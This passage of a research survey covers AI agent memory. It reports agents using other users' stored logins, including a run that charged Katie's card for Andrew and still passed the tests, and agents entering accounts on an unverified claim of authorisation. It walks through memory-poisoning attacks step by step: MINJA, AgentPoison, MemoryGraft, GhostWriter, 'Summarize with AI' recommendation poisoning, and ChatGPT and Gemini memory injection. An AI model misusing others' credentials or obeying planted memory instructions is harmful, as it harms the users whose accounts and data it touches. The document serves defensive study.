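- State: the other user's account has changed by the end of the run.

In AppWorld, none of these can happen without the one before it, so the probability of a changed account is a product:

$$P(\text{state})=P(\text{exposure})\times P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{exposure})\times P(\text{state}\mid\text{behaviour})$$

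The vertical bar means "given that". Counting only exposure amounts to setting the middle factor to 1, which makes almost every shared store look unsafe. A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task can miss actions in the wrong account. The formula would not cover all harm in apps where one user's session can alter another user's data, for example through shared files.

### Frequent exposure, little misuse

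So and colleagues collected all 763 different successful logins from the users' histories and stored one note for each. They searched this store for the credentials needed in 414 tasks. In their main configuration, the query contained the requester's name and the task, and an embedding search returned five notes. The returned notes included another user's credential for 84.7 per cent of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 combinations of note wording, query, search method and number of results, this figure ranged from 28.9 to 99.6 per cent. Only dividing the store by user removed the exposure.

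The agents rarely used another user's credentials after retrieving them. When the five notes described past episodes, DeepSeek Flash used another user's account in none of 60 runs. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, it did so in three. Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 30 runs with the same notes. When a language model wrote the notes instead, neither agent misused one in 60 runs, although another user's password was among the top five results for 57 of the 60 tasks.

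Zero cases in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a service that handled 10,000 such requests a day would enter the wrong account about 100 times a day.

### What made the stress test severe

To find out when agents do use another user's credentials, the researchers built a harder test with 35 tasks. The memory held the requester's logins for two to six apps, except that the researchers had replaced one the task needed with another user's working login. A heading described the list as credentials from "my previous sessions" that the agent could use to log in directly. The only warning was a username that did not match the requester.

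Each of the seven models used another user's login in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs (80 to 94 per cent) and changed that user's account in 4 to 15 runs. Sonnet changed the account most often. Every prompt contained another user's credential, Sonnet used it in 31 of 35 runs, and 15 of those 31 runs changed the account, so the product of the three factors is 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43 per cent. Without memory, no model entered a wrong account.

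The absence of the requester's own login had the largest effect on misuse. When the researchers restored it alongside the foreign one, misuse fell from 31 runs for each model to one for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet. Misuse also fell, to 10 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet, when the agent had three foreign logins for the same app instead of one. The heading was worded as if the user had written it, so an agent that used the login was arguably following instructions, as So and colleagues acknowledge. The agent had no way to ask the user in AppWorld, but it could look up the requester's real password through a separate service.

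Ordinary retrieval can produce similar conditions. For 79.5 per cent of the required apps, every note retrieved from the shared store belonged to another user. When DeepSeek received only the top note, worded as the user's own record, it used the wrong account in 34 to 36 of 60 runs, compared with 8 when it received five notes worded the same way. Retrieving fewer records saves tokens and limits what an attacker can extract, but here it made accidental misuse more likely.

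In one run, a user named Andrew asked for a pair of earbuds. DeepSeek logged into Katie's Amazon account, charged $230 to her saved card and sent the earbuds to her address. The run passed all nine of AppWorld's tests. Across DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, 29 runs used another user's account and still passed the official check.

The state measure also undercounts harm, because after most of the wrong Gmail logins the agent only read the other person's mail and changed nothing. Agents seldom noticed that the account wasn't their user's. In a related set of runs, DeepSeek looked at the profile after 12 of 98 logins to someone else's account, and Sonnet did so after 5 of 116.

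### Naming the owner, and what it costs

Katie's login ended with a tag naming her as the account's owner, but DeepSeek still used the login. In tests by So and colleagues, the form of such a label made a large difference. They compared a list of logins with sentences about earlier sessions, such as one saying that the agent had logged into Gmail for Norman Smith. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the wrong account.

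| Model | List, no owner | List, owner tag at the end | Sentence, no owner | Sentence naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

In results that include an earlier set of 30 tasks for DeepSeek and Sonnet, naming the owner in the sentence cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Sentences without owners led to misuse in 30 per cent of runs, less than in the stress test's headline figures, partly because they did not tell the agent to log in. The list did tell the agent to log in, and when the researchers moved the owner's name to the start of each line, DeepSeek still misused the login in 4 runs and Sonnet in 3.

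The effect doesn't depend on usernames that resemble the owner's name. On 35 tasks with phone numbers as usernames, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused 17 logins when the list omitted owner names and none when it included them. A general rule in the prompt to use only the requester's credentials helped less than including owner names. With the rule, misuse of the list without owner names fell from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

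To measure the cost, the researchers gave three of the models a clean memory with only the requester's own logins:

| Model | No memory | List with owner tags | Sentences naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 of 35 tasks | 29 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 18 | 17 |

With the sentences, each model completed three to five fewer tasks than with no memory, and one to four fewer than with the tagged list. Naming the owner may not have caused the drop. Agents looked up their passwords about as often whether or not the sentences named the owner, so the researchers conclude that the sentence format made agents rely less on memory, but they don't report whether it also reduced the number of completed tasks.

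The agents in the table did at least as well when they stored no passwords and looked them up each time, so a simpler remedy may be to keep credentials out of long-term memory altogether if the developer has a service that can supply them. Where that isn't possible, a name in the note helps, but it has to be right. When the researchers wrote the requester's name beside the foreign login, DeepSeek used that login in 13 runs and Sonnet in 19. In the list with the owner first, the counts were 32 and 30. The system should therefore take the owner from the authenticated session in which it writes the note.

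An agent can also be persuaded to use another person's credentials when they are correctly labelled with that person's name. When the prompt included an unverified statement of authorisation, DeepSeek entered the named person's account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8 of 10. Neither model did so without the statement.

These results all come from one simulation, mostly from notes that follow a template. So et al. also tested DeepSeek on τ-bench, a simulated shop where customers must authenticate before the agent acts for them. The top five retrieved notes included another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent accessed another customer's data in only one task, the same number as without memory. The separate identity check may have prevented misuse.

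### Why similarity search cannot enforce permission

Naming a credential's owner has an effect only after the credential has reached another user's prompt. To prevent exposure, the system has to exclude the credential during the search. It can't use similarity scores to do this because they don't depend on who is asking. If Marta and Paul type the same request, their queries have the same vector and the search returns the same records to both.

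Adding the requester's name to the query only shifts the scores, and the 84.7 per cent exposure occurred with the name included. A better embedding model doesn't supply the missing information either. In Flynt's tests, a much larger model was no more precise.

The remedy is to apply the permission rule before ranking. Let $M_\pi$ be the records in the store that the user or agent $\pi$ may read. Authorised top-k retrieval then chooses only among those:

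$$R_k^{\text{before}}(q,\pi)=\underset{S\subseteq M_\pi,\;|S|=\min(k,|M_\pi|)}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{m\in S}\text{sim}(q,m)$$

Filtering afterwards ranks the whole store and then removes what the user may not see:

$$R_k^{\text{after}}(q,\pi)=R_k(q)\cap M_\pi$$

Filtering by user before or after the search returns only permitted records if the scopes are correct, but filtering afterwards can leave fewer useful ones. If 99 users own equal shares of a store and the search favours none of them, five unfiltered results include none of the requester's records with probability $(98/99)^5$, or about 95 per cent.

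So and colleagues had a language model guess the owner of each retrieved note and kept only the requester's notes. This filter reduced the number of runs in which DeepSeek misused the top note from 35 of 60 to 0, but it left 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks with an empty memory. The model identified the owners of only 69 per cent of the unnamed notes, and none of the owners whose username was a phone number.

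Retrieving far more records before filtering can restore the lost recall, as the namespace study showed with 500 results. However, the forbidden records pass through more of the system before the filter removes them. In the credential experiment, the language model acting as the filter had to read other people's passwords.

### Filters that developers leave out

Filtering before ranking protects users only if every search applies the filter. AgentMemory, an open-source memory system, failed the tests in Flynt's benchmark for keeping users apart and for keeping projects apart. Flynt cites a later bug report that the system's shared search function lacked a filter, so one agent's memory could appear in another's context. The report concerns agents, so it may not explain why AgentMemory failed the test with separate users.

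Developers can easily leave out a user filter when searches run without one. In the memory service of Weaviate, a vector database, scope parameters are optional when searching and only narrow the results. A search that omits the user's identifier may therefore return records from all users without an error message.

In an example from Mem0's documentation, a search restricted to a travel-planning agent, with no user specified, returns the fact that someone called Cam avoids shellfish. The documentation advises developers to search by user and by agent in separate queries. Memories are labelled with both, but the developer has to choose the right label to search by. AWS's *Structured memory filtering with metadata in AgentCore Memory* describes similarly dividing memories into namespaces, for example one per client.

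The database can also enforce the rule itself, so that application code can't skip it. Elastic built a memory system with per-user access control inside its database and reports no leaks between customers in its own test of 168 questions. The result mainly shows that the rule covered the routes to the data that Elastic tested. A final ownership check on the returned records could catch a search that had skipped its filter. This check was one of the measures that blocked leakage in the MemLeak experiments.

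Some memory stores lack a field for filtering records by owner. *My Financial Agent Knew My Kid’s Rocket League Rank*, a personal blog post, describes a household where several agents wrote to one table that had no column identifying the agent. Of its 17 records, 16 belonged to a family member's assistant, and the system inserted them into the prompts of a financial agent and all the others. No outside party has confirmed the account, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require an attacker.

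### What users gain from sharing

Giving every user a separate store would prevent these accidents, but each agent would have to learn everything again. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Their system, ShareMem, keeps each user's preferences in a private store and shares only procedures. For example, a shared record might contain the steps for rebooking a flight, including one to check the seat preference, which the agent would look up in the current user's private store.

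ShareMem raised the proportion of correct steps in web navigation by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points across four models, compared with agents that learned only from their own user. The gains were 1.25 to 2.46 points in average success on service tasks such as travel booking, and 0.16 to 2.91 points in coding.

Sharing helped most when users had no relevant history of their own. In the web tests with one of the models, the researchers varied how often users already had experience with the website in question:

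| Tasks on websites the user's agent already knew | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 points |
| 49.6% | 1.30 points |
| 98.8% | −0.13 points |

A shared pool would therefore help Marta's assistant in its first weeks, but perhaps not at all after two years of similar trips. Sharing also lets one user's bad solution mislead another user's agent. Replacing correct human demonstrations with agents' own attempts lowered success by 5.90 points with ShareMem and by 1.53 points without sharing.

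Hu and colleagues also tested a version that retrieved other users' preferences as labelled hints and reserved seven of ten places for the current user's own. When they removed the reservation and ranked all preferences by similarity, fewer than two of the ten belonged to the current user on average, and performance fell. Even with the reservation, agents applied other people's preferences in some failed tasks, despite the labels and an explicit instruction not to. Sharing preferences also had little benefit. For all four models, ShareMem had higher average success in the service tasks and did better on coding without other users' preferences.

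These experiments measure performance but not how much private information ends up in the shared procedures. ShareMem instructs a language model to replace personal values with general placeholders, so the protection depends on how well the model follows that instruction.

### Who decides that a record is safe to share

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, tested that boundary with a system called MIXUA. It assigns each record to one of four scopes:

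| Scope | Who can read it | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | One user working with one agent | A date format the user wants only from that agent |
| User | One user, with any agent | The user's preferred file name |
| Agent | Every user of one agent | A quirk in how that agent calls tools |
| Global | Everyone | A bug in a software library |

The search ranks only records that the current user and agent may read. A language model makes the critical decision in assigning scopes to these records. After each task, Claude Opus 5 reads what the agent did and divides the useful details into a reusable part and a protected part. Separate calls then write records from each part, and ordinary code restricts records from the protected part to the pair or user scope.

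That guarantee depends on the first step, because the code allows a private detail into the global scope if the model puts it in the reusable part. The model makes this division without the user's approval. Its instructions forbid it to pass on identity numbers or credentials in either part, which would keep Marta's airline password out of the store if the model followed them.

The researchers gave invented users 171 tasks in each of three rounds, mostly programming and spreadsheet work. They planted files with personal information, such as a half-filled loan application, among the task files. Over the last two rounds, the success rates of the four versions of MIXUA were 12.8 to 16.3 percentage points higher than that of agents without memory. The gain was 4.3 points with memory private to each pair and 11.5 points with a single global store.

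In one case, an agent working on a programming puzzle opened a passport-renewal form and copied the holder's name, birth date and address into its working record. The model that divides the record into reusable and protected parts put the lesson about the puzzle in the reusable part and a note about the form in the protected part. Neither part contained any of the planted personal details.

Violations were rare in tests of MIXUA. Three of its four versions left no planted private fact in a forbidden scope in about 18,000 checks each. The fourth had four violations, about 0.02 per cent, which a periodic review of the store removed. In separate tests with more users, the version with periodic review had 3 violations in 57,913 checks with 20 users and none in 268,215 checks with 100 users.

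The counting method partly explains the low rate. Agents opened a planted file in only 11 to 26 per cent of attempts, and a fact that no agent has read cannot leak. In the version with four violations, agents opened a planted file in 11 per cent of attempts, so the rate among facts in opened files would be roughly 0.2 per cent if the checks were evenly spread. Most checks also looked for exact text, and a second model looked for paraphrases in only a fifth of them.

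Preferences crossed between users more often, appearing in another user's memory in 0.9 to 4.8 per cent of checks. A preferred file name reveals little, but Marta's seat preference comes from a medical problem, and a model may not recognise which harmless-looking habits reveal something private.

With the LLM writer and the periodic review, MIXUA cost $3.43 per task, compared with $0.60 for private pair memory and $0.30 for no memory. With 100 users it gained 5.8 points, no better than the 7.3 points gained by a single global store, which cost about half as much. MIXUA also has no scope for groups, so a project secret meant for a team of five would have to be available to only one person or to everyone.

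Sharing procedures therefore has a measurable benefit, but there is very little reason to pool credentials, because a new user gains nothing from somebody else's password. Wang and colleagues say a real service would need users' consent before sharing what it learned from them, and would have to let them inspect and delete it. It would also need defences against contributors who deliberately write misleading lessons, which the researchers did not test.

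## Poisoning a shared memory through ordinary queries

A shared memory also lets one user deliberately mislead another without any special access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes an attack of this kind called MINJA. The attacker asks the agent questions, as any user would, and the agent itself writes the misleading records to memory. When someone else later asks about the same subject, the agent retrieves those records as examples and follows them.

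### Attacks that write to the store directly

An earlier attack, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), needed much more access. The paper assumes that the attacker can place records in the store, for instance because a third party hosts it or because it draws on pages that anyone can edit. It also assumes that the attacker knows the embedding model, although the attack often worked on other embedding models too.

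AgentPoison uses an automated method that searches for a trigger, a few words that move any query containing them to one small region of the embedding space, far from ordinary queries. The planted records contain the same words, so they fill the top k results whenever the trigger appears. Queries without the trigger retrieve the usual records, so the agent seems to work normally.

Chen and colleagues planted 20 poisoned records among about 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, 4 among 10,000 in a question-answering agent's and 2 among about 700 in the medical agent's. On average, the agents retrieved only poisoned records in 81 per cent of the tests, and the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 63 per cent. The abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80 per cent, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the final-effect figure.

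A MINJA attacker can't write to the store, alter the agent or add a trigger to anyone's query. The attack requires all users to share one memory, as they do in the medical and shopping agents from the extraction experiments.

### How the agent writes the misleading record

Suppose the attacker wants the medical agent to confuse patient A with patient B. In outline, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false claim that A's data is now in B's file. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it at the start of its reasoning and looks up B. It then stores the question with this reasoning.
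2. The attacker asks again with part of the claim removed. The agent retrieves the first record as an example and reasons in the same way.
3. The attacker keeps shortening the claim until only the ordinary question remains. The stored record now pairs an unremarkable question about A with reasoning that leads to B.
4. A clinician asks about A. The question resembles the stored one, so the agent retrieves the record, follows its reasoning and answers with B's data.

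The attack deliberately exploits experience-following. Repeating the false claim at the start of the reasoning matters because an agent that copies this first step has a reason to look up the wrong patient.

The shortening makes the record easier to retrieve and also leaves more versions of it in memory. For each pair of patients, the attacker used 15 questions in five versions each, and the medical agent stores everything, so one attack could leave up to 75 poisoned records. However, most of the attack's success doesn't depend on the shortening. In a test with three pairs of medications, leaving it out lowered the success rate only from 87.8 to 82.2 per cent.

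Storing only successful tasks is a weak protection here, because the shopping agent relies on the user to judge whether a task succeeded, and the user is the attacker.

### What the two success rates count

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. The medical agent confused one patient with another in the MIMIC-III dataset and one medication with another in the eICU dataset. The shopping agent searched for a different product, such as floss picks instead of a children's toothbrush. The third agent answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For each row of the table, the researchers ran nine attacks with different pairs and mixed the attack questions with 30 or 50 unrelated ones from regular users.

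| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical, medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple choice | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Multiple choice | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |

Injection success is the share of the attacker's questions that led the agent to produce the intended misleading reasoning. Attack success is the share of new, later questions about the victim's patient, medication, product or term that led to the same result. The researchers measured attack success after all the attacker's questions, including any that had failed, so it already accounts for failed injections and does not need to be multiplied by injection success.

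Other papers often summarise the results as injection success above 95 per cent and attack success above 70 per cent. Injection success is above 95 per cent in all six rows, but attack success is above 70 per cent in only three. Injection success averages 98.2 per cent and attack success 76.8 per cent.

The attacks also differ in how easily a victim would notice them. The multiple-choice attack was meant to move the answer four letters forward, from B to F, for example. F is not one of the four options, so a user would see at once that something was wrong. A clinician who asks for a patient's first recorded weight and gets another patient's has much less reason for suspicion. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by less than two points for the medical and shopping agents and by ten for the multiple-choice agent.

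GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was no more resistant on the multiple-choice questions, where the attack success rate against it was above 90 per cent. These results don't show how a 2026 model would respond to the false claim.

### Legitimate records weaken the attack

The medical agent's store began with four records and the other two agents' stores began empty, which favours the attacker. When Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison, they added 700 records to the medical agent's store because almost every attack they tried worked when it held only the original four.

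Dong and colleagues varied the number of unrelated questions from regular users but kept the number of attack questions fixed. The table shows attack success for three pairs per agent.

| Unrelated questions | Medical, patients | Medical, medications | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

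Only the attack on patients declined steeply. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about patients are short and similar in structure, so records about other patients compete for the top k. A request for a particular product has fewer close neighbours, and a hundred other purchases hardly affect the attack. Records from an earlier attack on a different pair also lowered attack success, from 50 to 30 per cent for one pair of patients and from 86.7 to 70 per cent for one pair of medications.

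Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, retested MINJA on the medical agent with two small models from 2024. They used one pair of patients, one question about the length of a stay in intensive care and 50 wordings of the false claim. The agent's memory was either empty or held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim's patient. The attacker sent two requests in the first two rows below and four in the others. Doubling the number of requests made no significant difference by itself.

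| Store at the start | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: injection | GPT-4o-mini: attack | Llama 3.1 8B: injection | Llama 3.1 8B: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 27% | 7% | over 99% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 100% | 38% | 98% | 27% |

Six legitimate records therefore almost stopped the attack when the agent retrieved three records, but the attack regained much of its success when the agent retrieved more. This fits Dash and colleagues' finding that aggressive writing and retrieval, which help agents on long tasks, also give attackers more opportunities.

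Sunil and colleagues use "injection" in two ways, so the injection figures need careful reading. For GPT-4o-mini, it means that a poisoned record reached the victim's prompt, and for Llama, that the agent accepted the record into memory. Neither matches the definition in the original study.

If the GPT-4o-mini figures do measure retrieval, they separate two effects of legitimate records, which push poisoned records out of the top k and give the model correct examples to follow when both kinds are in the prompt. With no legitimate records in the store, a poisoned record in the prompt misled the agent 62 per cent of the time. With six legitimate records and four poisoned ones, the prompt had room for ten records and should have contained the whole store, but the poison misled the agent only 38 per cent of the time.

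But the retest probably exaggerates the protection. The shortened requests that Sunil and colleagues give as examples still contain the false claim, whereas MINJA removes it completely. Their agent also retrieved records by edit distance, which penalises the extra words. Two of the six legitimate records concerned the right patient, but a patient admitted that morning would have no such records. The samples may also be small, since the unrounded figures for GPT-4o-mini in the second row, 6.67 and 26.67 per cent, would fit 1 and 4 out of 15 runs.

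Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a hospital with millions of records. But the shopping results show that a large number of records makes the attack very difficult only if enough of them resemble the victim's question.

### Why a diluted record can still do harm

A larger store usually means more questions, and each question is another chance to retrieve the poisoned record. To see how this offsets dilution, suppose one poisoned record concerns patient A and every question about A adds a correct record. If all records about A are equally similar to the next question, question number $i$ finds $i$ records and retrieves the poisoned one with probability $k/i$, or with certainty while $i\le k$. The expected number of prompts that contain it after $N$ questions, for $N\ge k$, is

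$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(1,\frac{k}{i}\right)=k+k\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\frac{1}{i}$$

| Questions about A | Chance of retrieval at the last question, k = 3 | Prompts reached in total, k = 3 | Prompts reached in total, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 6.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 3% | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20.0 | 55.6 |

When $k$ is 3, the risk per question falls by a factor of 100 between the tenth question and the thousandth, while the total number of prompts reached roughly triples, because it grows logarithmically. Most of the harm comes early, so an attacker would do best to poison a subject before other users have asked much about it.

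The calculation assumes that every new record is correct, but the medical agent stores all its answers, including wrong ones caused by the poison. In the extreme case, the agent retrieves a single example and always copies it. The chance that a new record is poisoned then equals the poisoned share of the store, so the expected share stays the same however large the store grows. Real agents fall between these two cases, and dilution helps less the more often they store wrong answers caused by the poison.

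### Attempts to detect the poison

Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check each request before the agent processed it. When its instructions described this attack, GPT-4o caught 261 of 270 attack requests to the medical agent but none of the 225 to the other two agents. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 244 of the 270 and 82 of the 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate questions about patients, which would make the medical agent nearly unusable.

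Comparing embeddings didn't separate poisoned records from legitimate ones either, because the two lay close together. This is expected, since the attack works by making the stored question look ordinary.

Sunil and colleagues built two defences. The first checks requests for suspicious wording and the agent's output for dangerous code or irrelevance. The second gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, stores only those with high scores, lowers the scores as records age and screens them again at retrieval. They ran both together against 101 attack requests:

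- With GPT-4o-mini as agent and guard, the system rejected all 23 candidate records. No poison got in, but the agent had no new memories to use.
- With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were poisoned. Every accepted record had a perfect score of 1.0, so screening at retrieval would have removed none of them at the standard threshold.

The score even included a comparison with ground truth. Sunil and colleagues do not report an attack success rate with the defences on, so the effect of the 54 records on later answers is unknown.

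### Planting invented successes through a document

Some attackers cannot question the agent but can get it to read a file. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, tested this with DataInterpreter, a data analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a file that looks like project documentation but contains code. The agent runs the code, which builds a memory store with records of supposedly successful past tasks. Some records recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed, and label them as safe.

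The planted store held 110 records, 10 of them poisoned. Over 12 ordinary data tasks, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them (48 per cent) poisoned. Random selection would have retrieved about four poisoned records. One reason is that the agent combined the top three results of a word-based search with the top three of an embedding search, so a poisoned record needed to rank highly in only one of them.

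These figures cover only retrieval. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often it did. They also wrote the tasks and all 110 records, including the 100 harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would retrieve the poisoned records from a memory filled through real work.

The access that each attack requires is quite different:

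| Attack | What the attacker needs | What brings the record back |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Permission to write to the store, and knowledge of an embedding model | Trigger words in the victim's query |
| MINJA | An ordinary account on an agent with shared memory | A question about the same patient, medication, product or term |
| MemoryGraft | A document that the agent reads and whose code it runs | A task similar to a planted one |

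Lin and colleagues warn that success rates from such studies are not directly comparable. MemoryGraft needs no account, but it relies on an agent that runs code from a stranger's document. Such an agent is already at serious risk, because the same code could perhaps delete or upload files immediately. Srivastava and He describe their setting as close to one in which the attacker knows the system's internals, because the attacker knows which files the agent will read.

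The difference in access also affects which defences work. Srivastava and He propose that the agent cryptographically sign each record of a task it has completed and checked, and ignore unsigned records at retrieval. They did not test this, but it should exclude records that outside code has written into the store. It would do much less against MINJA, because the agent completes the task itself and would sign the poisoned record unless its check detected the wrong patient.

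### What separate memories leave open

If every user had a separate memory, the attacker's records would stay in the attacker's own store and MINJA would not affect other users. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over the victim's account. But an attacker who controls Marta's account can already read her bookings and act in her name, so poisoning her memory would mainly let the harm continue after she recovers the account.

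A more practical difficulty is that some agents have good reason to share procedures, as in ShareMem and MIXUA, and MINJA works by planting misleading ones. Limiting a shared memory to one hospital ward would mean fewer possible attackers and victims, but any user could still poison it.

Separate memories also don't protect against text that reaches the agent from outside. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, criticise both AgentPoison and MINJA for assuming access to the store or the agent. The objection to MINJA is fair for a personal assistant, but less so for a hospital agent that all staff can use. Their own attack, GhostWriter, needs only the victim's email address. In one example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address and later sends the user's message to the attacker. Across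 five agents and four models, about 98 per cent of such attempts got the false information into memory, and the average activation rate was about 60 per cent.

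## Memory poisoning in deployed products

Researchers built the MINJA, AgentPoison and GhostWriter attacks and ran them on test systems. The clearest evidence of people outside research trying to plant memories in commercial assistants comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that also sent the reader's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this practice AI recommendation poisoning.

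### From a click to a recommendation

Most major assistants accept links that carry a request inside the web address. Clicking the link opens the assistant with the request already filled in, so a website can write the user's message for her. Suppose Marta is reading about Tokyo hotels on a booking site and clicks the button:

1. The link opens her assistant with a request to summarise the article. The same request asks the assistant to remember the booking site as a trusted source for travel.
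2. The assistant writes the summary. If it also follows the second half of the request, it stores a record such as "User trusts this site for travel bookings."
3. In June, Marta asks where to book a hotel. The record reaches the prompt along with her seat preference, and the assistant may put that site first.

Marta could read the whole request by hovering over the summary button, but few people check that closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Microsoft screenshot in which hovering over the button shows a link to the assistant Perplexity that contains the "remember" instruction.

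The prefilled request arrives as Marta's own message, whereas hidden text on a web page arrives in a tool result, which ranks lower. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from external content among Copilot's protections, but that alone would not catch an instruction that appears to come from the user. Copilot's filters for known injection patterns seem more relevant here.

Microsoft's evidence is strongest for the first step, since its researchers found real links containing such requests. For the second, they used a fictional website and showed that an assistant's saved memories then listed it as a trusted source. For the third, they offer only an invented story about a finance chief who signs a multi-year cloud contract based on a poisoned recommendation.

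### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The report's summary lists "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. Some press accounts give the number of prompts as the number of companies. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, refers to more than 50 companies. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) has the right figures.

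All 50 examples are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the record or whether any recommendation changed. It says only that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour people had previously reported in Copilot, which suggests that some protections work.

The report includes a search query that lets Microsoft's business customers find employees who clicked such links. Its other queries look for assistant links containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". They would also match a link that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to cite its sources, but would miss one that asks it to "keep this site in mind". If the researchers found their 50 examples in a similar way, it is less surprising that all of them contained such wording. Microsoft doesn't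 say how many links it reviewed, so we can't calculate a rate from the 50 prompts.

Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. Most of the examples in the report add a single clause to an ordinary request for a summary. The most aggressive ones were meant to store whole paragraphs of advertising, with product features and selling points. One prompt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website.

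Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a software package with ready-made buttons. Their promoters describe them as a way to gain a presence in AI memory, much as firms have long sought higher rankings in search results. Because the buttons cost almost nothing, a company could profit from them even if they usually failed. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 people click, the assistant stores the record for one in ten, and one in five of those later asks a relevant question, the record would be added to 200 prompts.

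Third parties could cause some of the harm. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site might also trust what strangers post there.

### ChatGPT: a fix for the leak but not for the write

Almost two years earlier, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that outside text could write to an assistant's memory. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, covers three routes into ChatGPT's memory: connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. The memory feature was then new and on by default. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

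A month later he sent a more serious demonstration that combined memory with an older flaw, which he describes in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When an app displays an image from the web, it sends the image's address to the server that hosts it. Attackers can therefore receive a user's words by getting ChatGPT to put them into the address of an image on a server they control. OpenAI had added a check on such addresses to the web version in December 2023, but the check ran in the app rather than on OpenAI's servers, and the new macOS and Android apps shipped without it.

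In one demonstration, a user asked the ChatGPT macOS app about an untrusted web page, and the page made ChatGPT store a memory instructing it to leak the user's conversations. From then on, the app sent every message and reply to the attacker's server, including those in new conversations. The image used to send them could be invisible to the user.

OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247. The fix stopped the data from leaving through images, but Rehberger noted that a website could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories.

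OpenAI also used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages without access to the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, reports a way around this. Text on a web page caused SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT then followed them. An attacker could put the text in the comments on a popular article. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed the problem when Tenable wrote the advisory. Current versions of ChatGPT may behave differently.

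### Gemini: saved memories and calendar invitations

Google's Gemini had a protection that ChatGPT lacked in the first demonstrations. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that Gemini generally does not use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted data. In early 2025, Rehberger got past this with a document that told Gemini to save a false memory the next time the user said or did something likely. When that happened, Gemini was responding to the user rather than the document.

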